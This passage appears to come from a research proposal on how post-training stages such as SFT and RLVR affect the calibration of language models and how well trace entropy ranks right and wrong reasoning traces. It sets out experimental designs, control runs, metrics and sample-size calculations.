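| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common because the model gave about four times as many confident answers and the share of them that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%. Calibration at high confidence therefore got worse at every stage, though RLVR worsened it the least.

The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Base Mistral-7B makes 97 confident errors in one of the paper's tables, 63 in another and 186 in a third, each time on 22,267 questions. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from three instruction-tuned models, between 49% and 85% of the extra confident errors disappeared. This suggests that the format matters more than they conclude, since they attribute most of the increase in overconfidence to changed weights and treat the format as a minor factor. Anyone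 who repeats this design should test every checkpoint with and without the chat format.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 after instruction tuning. This would count against the idea that the ranking survives, except that the test seems to have concentrated on errors the models made with high confidence, where a confidence signal fails.

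None of these studies measured whether trace entropy ranks reasoning traces, and no one appears to have measured this across the OLMo-3 stages. Doing so is the most useful next step because it requires few resources.

Researchers could also reuse the comparison that Victor Wang and colleagues made between pretraining checkpoints. On questions that only one of the SFT and RLVR checkpoints gets right, it would show whether confidence moves with correctness. Exactly one of the two answers is right by construction, so researchers have to adjust the confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$ before they can assess calibration. The first becomes

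$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}$$

For example, confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.73 and 0.27. The formula assumes that, given the two confidences, whether one answer is right is independent of whether the other is.

Comparing released checkpoints can show at which stage calibration changes, but not fully why. Each stage differs in both data and objective, and each starts from the model the previous stage produced. RLVR, for example, might affect calibration only in a model that has already gone through SFT.

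### Design 2: train one base model in several ways

To isolate the cause, researchers can start several runs from one base model, give them the same problems and change only the training signal. Six kinds of run would cover the main hypotheses:

| Run | Training signal | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | GRPO with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one | The main claim |
| Random reward | GRPO with a coin toss for each trace | Effects of the algorithm itself |
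| Format-only reward | GRPO with 1 for any complete answer in the required form | Learning to finish and present an answer |
| SFT on own correct traces | Imitation of the base model's own right traces | Selecting right traces, without reinforcement learning |
| SFT on teacher traces | Imitation of a stronger model's long traces | Long reasoning |
| Calibration reward | Correctness plus a Brier score for stated confidence | A positive control |

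A reward set by coin toss contains no information about correctness, so if it strengthened the signal as much as the correctness reward did, learning which answers are right couldn't be the cause. The likelier explanation would be that the algorithm makes already probable tokens more probable, for instance through clipping. If only the correctness reward strengthened the signal, that would rule out this explanation.

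The format-only run tests whether formatting could explain the signal. A base model may ramble, stop early or leave its answer where the grader can't find it, and such traces count as wrong. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.0% on MATH-500 before training and 71.8% after GRPO. Without a format-only run, it's hard to know how much of a jump like this comes from better reasoning. If the signal appeared equally under a format-only reward, the mix of readable and unreadable traces would be the first explanation to check.

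SFT on the model's own correct traces is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. With $a$ for the model's accuracy on a problem and $R$ for the reward, the gradient of expected accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = a\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y) \mid R=1]$$

The expectation on the right is the direction SFT on correct traces moves the model. The two methods therefore start in the same direction on any single problem, but they weight problems differently. With equal numbers of traces per problem, SFT weights all problems equally. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes its weight about $\sqrt{a/(1-a)}$, or 0.58 at 25% accuracy and 1.73 at 75% (ignoring clipping and the division by length). Reinforcement learning also keeps drawing new traces from the updated model. If this SFT run produced the signal, selecting correct traces would be enough to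 produce it. Otherwise, the repeated sampling or the weighting would matter.

SFT on a teacher's reasoning traces would test whether long reasoning produces calibration. If calibration emerges in this run, which uses no reward, then the student doesn't need RLVR, though its teacher may have been trained with it. A second run, in which the same teacher writes short solutions, would separate the effect of length from the effect of a better teacher.

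The calibration reward is a positive control that shows whether the experiment can detect an improvement at all. It isn't fully dependable, because in Wang and colleagues' training curves for verbalised confidence, several methods of this kind improved ECE and Brier score while AUROC got worse. The reward also acts on stated confidence, so it can't serve as a positive control for trace entropy. For that measure, researchers could add a small bonus for low entropy in right traces and high entropy in wrong ones.

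A DPO run would be a reasonable addition, but its result would depend on the preference pairs. Xie and colleagues used an empty response as the rejected answer for GSM8K and TriviaQA, which taught the model to prefer answering over not answering, rather than right answers over wrong ones. Pairs of right and wrong traces for the same problem would be a fairer test.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Li and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation from one instruction-tuned model, and Finlay and colleagues compared correctness and calibration rewards for verbalised confidence at two model sizes. Comparing all six from base models, with trace entropy as the measure, is still a proposal.

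The closest existing work on trace entropy is by Song Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 base models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and five related methods, all using correctness rewards. They compared right and wrong traces on the same questions, keeping only questions with at least eight of each, which left 40 to 57 per model. Wrong traces had higher average entropy in all 12 trained models, and the confidence interval excluded equality in ten. The other two models were trained with GTPO, a variant that drove entropy close to zero early in training.

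Question difficulty can't explain this result, so the result is some of the best evidence against a pure artefact. But the ratios are reported only for the trained models, and we would also need them for the starting models to tell whether training created the difference.

A ratio of averages can also be high when AUROC is close to chance. Suppose all the right traces and nine in ten wrong ones have an entropy of 0.3, and the remaining wrong ones are gibberish with an entropy of 2.0. The ratio of wrong to right average entropy is 1.57, but the AUROC is only 0.55. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found almost no within-problem discrimination by entropy in other models.

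Each training run needs to be repeated with several random seeds. Song Yu and colleagues used one seed, and one of their 7-billion-parameter runs collapsed between steps 3,600 and 4,000, with MATH-500 accuracy falling from 60.8% to 0.2%. Calibration can also shift without a collapse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports considerable changes in calibration after a single epoch of SFT, and significant differences between three seeds trained for the same number of epochs.

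If AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an assumed figure), the 95% interval for the difference between two kinds of training is about ±0.07 with three seeds each and ±0.04 with five. Testing more answers doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation between seeds.

Repeating the experiments on a second model family would help show whether the result depends on one developer's pretraining. OLMo-3 7B and Marin 8B would make a good pair because both have public training data and intermediate checkpoints. Qwen would be riskier because there is evidence that it memorised benchmarks. Running six kinds of run with three seeds each on both families would take 36 training runs, which is feasible at this size but expensive.

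### Design 3: separate the writer from the scorer

Post-training changes both the traces a model writes and the probabilities it assigns to any given trace. Comparing the entropy of a base model's traces with that of a trained model's traces does not separate these two effects.

The remedy is to let one model write and another score. The scorer reads the finished trace and computes its next-token probabilities at each position, without writing anything itself. With a base and a trained model, this gives four AUROCs. These are invented values:

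| | Base model scores | Trained model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base model writes | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained model writes | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The usual comparison uses only 0.55 and 0.70, a gain of 0.15. Changing the writer adds 0.11 when the base model is the scorer and 0.12 when the trained model is, an average of 0.115. Changing the scorer adds 0.03 or 0.04, an average of 0.035. About three quarters of the gain in this example therefore comes from what the model writes.

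Other patterns would have other meanings. The columns below give the writer first and the scorer second.

| Base, base | Base, trained | Trained, base | Trained, trained | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.70 | Training made the text more revealing |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Training made the probabilities more informative about any text |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.70 | The trained model's probabilities are informative only about its own traces |
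| 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | The signal was there before training |

Comparisons along a row are the cleanest because both scorers read the same traces with the same marks. Comparisons down a column need more controls because changing the writer also changes accuracy, trace length and which problems have both right and wrong traces.

The base model may score the trained model's traces accurately only because they contain conflicting results from the trained model's checks. Accurate scores therefore don't prove that the base model had any relevant information beforehand.

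A useful experiment would have an unrelated model of similar ability score the reasoning traces. If it scores them as well as the base model of the model that produced them, the information is in the text and doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Victor Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work on "generalized correctness models", which predict whether other models' answers are right and are about as well calibrated as those models' own estimates, or better.

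Tan and colleagues filled in one row of such a table for short answers by scoring instruction-tuned models' responses with both the tuned and the base versions, and they reported ECE. The proposed experiment would extend this to long traces, measure within-problem AUROC, and include every checkpoint from Design 1. Four checkpoints would give 16 combinations of generating and scoring checkpoints. The extra compute is modest, since scoring a trace takes one pass through the model.

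The models that generate the traces should all sample at the same temperature, preferably 1, and the models that score them should receive identically formatted text. Unfamiliar formatting can raise a scorer's entropy throughout a trace. This distorts the ranking only if it affects right and wrong traces differently, which could happen if, for example, wrong traces contained more of the trained model's habitual phrases.

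### What to measure

Every comparison should report calibration and discrimination separately. When entropy is the confidence measure, researchers can fit a curve on the base model that converts entropy into the probability of a correct answer, then apply the same curve to later checkpoints on a different set of problems. If a gap opens between confidence and accuracy, the relationship between entropy and accuracy has changed. If refitting the curve closes the gap and AUROC hasn't changed, training has worsened calibration without affecting how well entropy separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

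Experiments on stated confidence also need to account for ties, because a model can get an AUROC of 0.5 either by ordering its answers at random or by stating the same confidence every time. *The Illusion of Certainty* proposes strict pairwise ranking, which gives ties no credit. Under this metric, a model that always states 100% scores 0, while one that orders its answers at random without ties still scores 0.5.

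The main outcome should be within-problem AUROC, which requires repeated samples. Researchers would sample 64 traces for each problem, keep the problems with at least eight right and eight wrong traces, compute the AUROC for each, and average the results with equal weight. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time would produce only about three right traces in 64, so it would need at least 160 to reach eight on average. Without the extra samples, the comparison would drop the problems on which training helped most.

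Experiments should compare the base and trained models in two ways. Giving both models the same problems keeps difficulty fixed, but the trained model usually solves more of them. Choosing problems that each model solves about half the time equalises accuracy, but the trained model's problems are then harder. A result that holds in both comparisons is much more convincing. Comparing the RL-Zero models with the base model on GSM8K roughly matches accuracy without selecting problems, since Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL-Zero models got 49% to 61% right and the base model 56%.

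Differences in answer length can reverse a conclusion about whether SFT reduces confident errors. Huang and colleagues found that, at a confidence threshold of 0.95, a Mistral model's rate of confident errors fell from 0.84% before SFT to 0.06% after it. But the SFT model's answers were about 11 tokens long, compared with about three for the base model, and the extra function words lowered the average token probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 6.62% against 6.02%.

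For long traces, researchers can pair each wrong trace with a right one of similar length for the same problem and count how often the wrong one has higher entropy. They should also report the unmatched result, because training may itself make wrong traces longer. In *Know What You Know* (2026), wrong traces from two models distilled from R1 tended to have higher entropy than right ones of comparable length, which gives some reason to expect a difference that length doesn't explain. Entropy in the final answer separated right from wrong more clearly than entropy in the thinking did, so researchers should score the two parts separately.

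The problems should be newer than all the training data, including the data used to train any teacher model. Contest problems first published in 2026 would qualify for the OLMo-3 models in the December 2025 paper. Researchers can at least search public training data for older problems. Karouzos and colleagues looked for runs of 13 words or word pieces shared between OLMo-3's post-training data and their 15 test sets. Nine sets had an overlap of 2% or less, and the other six, including two from the MATH benchmark, had between 7% and 30%.

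Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole problems. Each round draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the traces for each, and recomputes the difference between the models. Treating 64 traces of one problem as independent samples would make the confidence intervals far too narrow.

Finally, before collecting results, researchers should register their predictions, the formula, the main outcome, the smallest difference that matters and the rules for excluding traces. Registration let *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) separate the negative result of its planned experiment on Gemma 3 4B from the positive result of a later analysis. In that study, training also changed the model's answers from the form "Answer: C" to a lowercase letter followed by text, which a program written for the first form could misread. Wu and Wei recorded their predictions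 for larger models before measuring those models. They also plot 1 − AUROC on a logarithmic scale, because gains at high AUROC otherwise look smaller than they are.

### How much data is enough?

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUROC. With $A$ for the AUROC, $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

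$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is approximately the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random right answer has higher confidence than both of two random wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.70, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576.

| Right and wrong answers | Standard error at 0.70 | Approximate 95% interval |
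|---|---|---|
| 15 of each | 0.097 | 0.51 to 0.89 |
| 100 of each | 0.037 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 230 of each | 0.024 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

A single AIME set, with one answer to each of 30 problems, belongs in the first row at best. GPT-OSS got 26 right and four wrong on AIME 2024, which would give a standard error of about 0.13 at 0.70.

Comparing two models takes more data because both estimates are uncertain. For large samples with $n$ answers of each kind, the variance of an AUROC is about $V/n$, where $V = Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2$. This gives 0.159 at an AUROC of 0.60 and 0.135 at 0.70. To detect the difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

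$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.159+0.135)}{0.10^2} \approx 230$$

right answers and as many wrong ones. Separating 0.60 from 0.65 would take about 965 of each.

These numbers assume independent answers, such as one trace per problem. For within-problem AUROC, the number of problems matters more than the number of traces per problem. Suppose the true AUROC has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across problems, and each problem has 16 right and 16 wrong traces. With 30 problems, the standard error of the average is 0.033. Quadrupling the traces per problem reduces it only to 0.029, while quadrupling the number of problems reduces it to 0.017.

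Under the same assumptions, separating 0.60 from 0.70 takes about 50 problems per model, and separating 0.60 from 0.65 takes about 200. Testing both models on the same problems would lower these figures if the problems that are easy to rank for one model are also easy to rank for the other. Only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails count, so the initial collection must be considerably larger.

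### What each hypothesis predicts

The AUROCs in this table are within-problem values, measured with the controls above.

| Hypothesis | Released checkpoints | Training runs | Writer and scorer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR creates the signal | AUROC near 0.5 until RLVR, then a clear rise, also in RL-Zero | Correctness reward works; random reward, format-only reward and SFT do not | Above 0.5 only when the RLVR model writes or scores | No firm prediction |
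| Any training on long reasoning creates it | Rise at Think SFT, little change afterwards | Teacher traces work about as well as the correctness reward | Trained model's traces score well, probably with either scorer | No firm prediction |
| Post-training exposes what the base model held | Weak for entropy in the base model, but above 0.5 for another measure, such as a trained probe | Several kinds of training work, some of them quickly | Base model scores trained traces nearly as well as the trained model does | No firm prediction |
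| The effect is an artefact | Near 0.5 throughout, even if the pooled AUROC rises | No real difference between the runs | All four values near 0.5 | Apparent changes shrink with the controls |
| Post-training keeps the ranking but damages calibration | Above 0.5 and flat | Correctness reward raises confidence but not AUROC | Both scorers rank equally well, but the trained one is more confident | Overconfidence grows, and refitting the curve repairs most of it |

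The results may not fit a single row. A small rise in AUROC at every stage would fit both exposure and a slow accumulation of new information. If AUROC rose during RLVR in the Think branch but not in RL-Zero, reinforcement learning might depend on earlier SFT, but RL-Zero could also have shown no rise because it trained for less time or on different problems. A rise after SFT on the model's own correct traces would be hard to interpret, since those traces contain the same information about correctness that RLVR uses.

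A null result in the base model would be the hardest to interpret. Entropy at 0.5 doesn't mean the information is absent, and a successful probe wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. A signal in OLMo-3's base model would also be ambiguous, because it might come from ordinary text or from the thinking traces mixed in during midtraining. Testing the checkpoint from before midtraining could distinguish these sources, provided it solves enough problems to produce both right and wrong traces.

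These experiments would also leave open whether the answer depends on model size. They are practical at 7 or 8 billion parameters and possible at 32 billion for released checkpoints. A clear result at those sizes might not hold for the largest commercial models, which only their developers can test in the same way.
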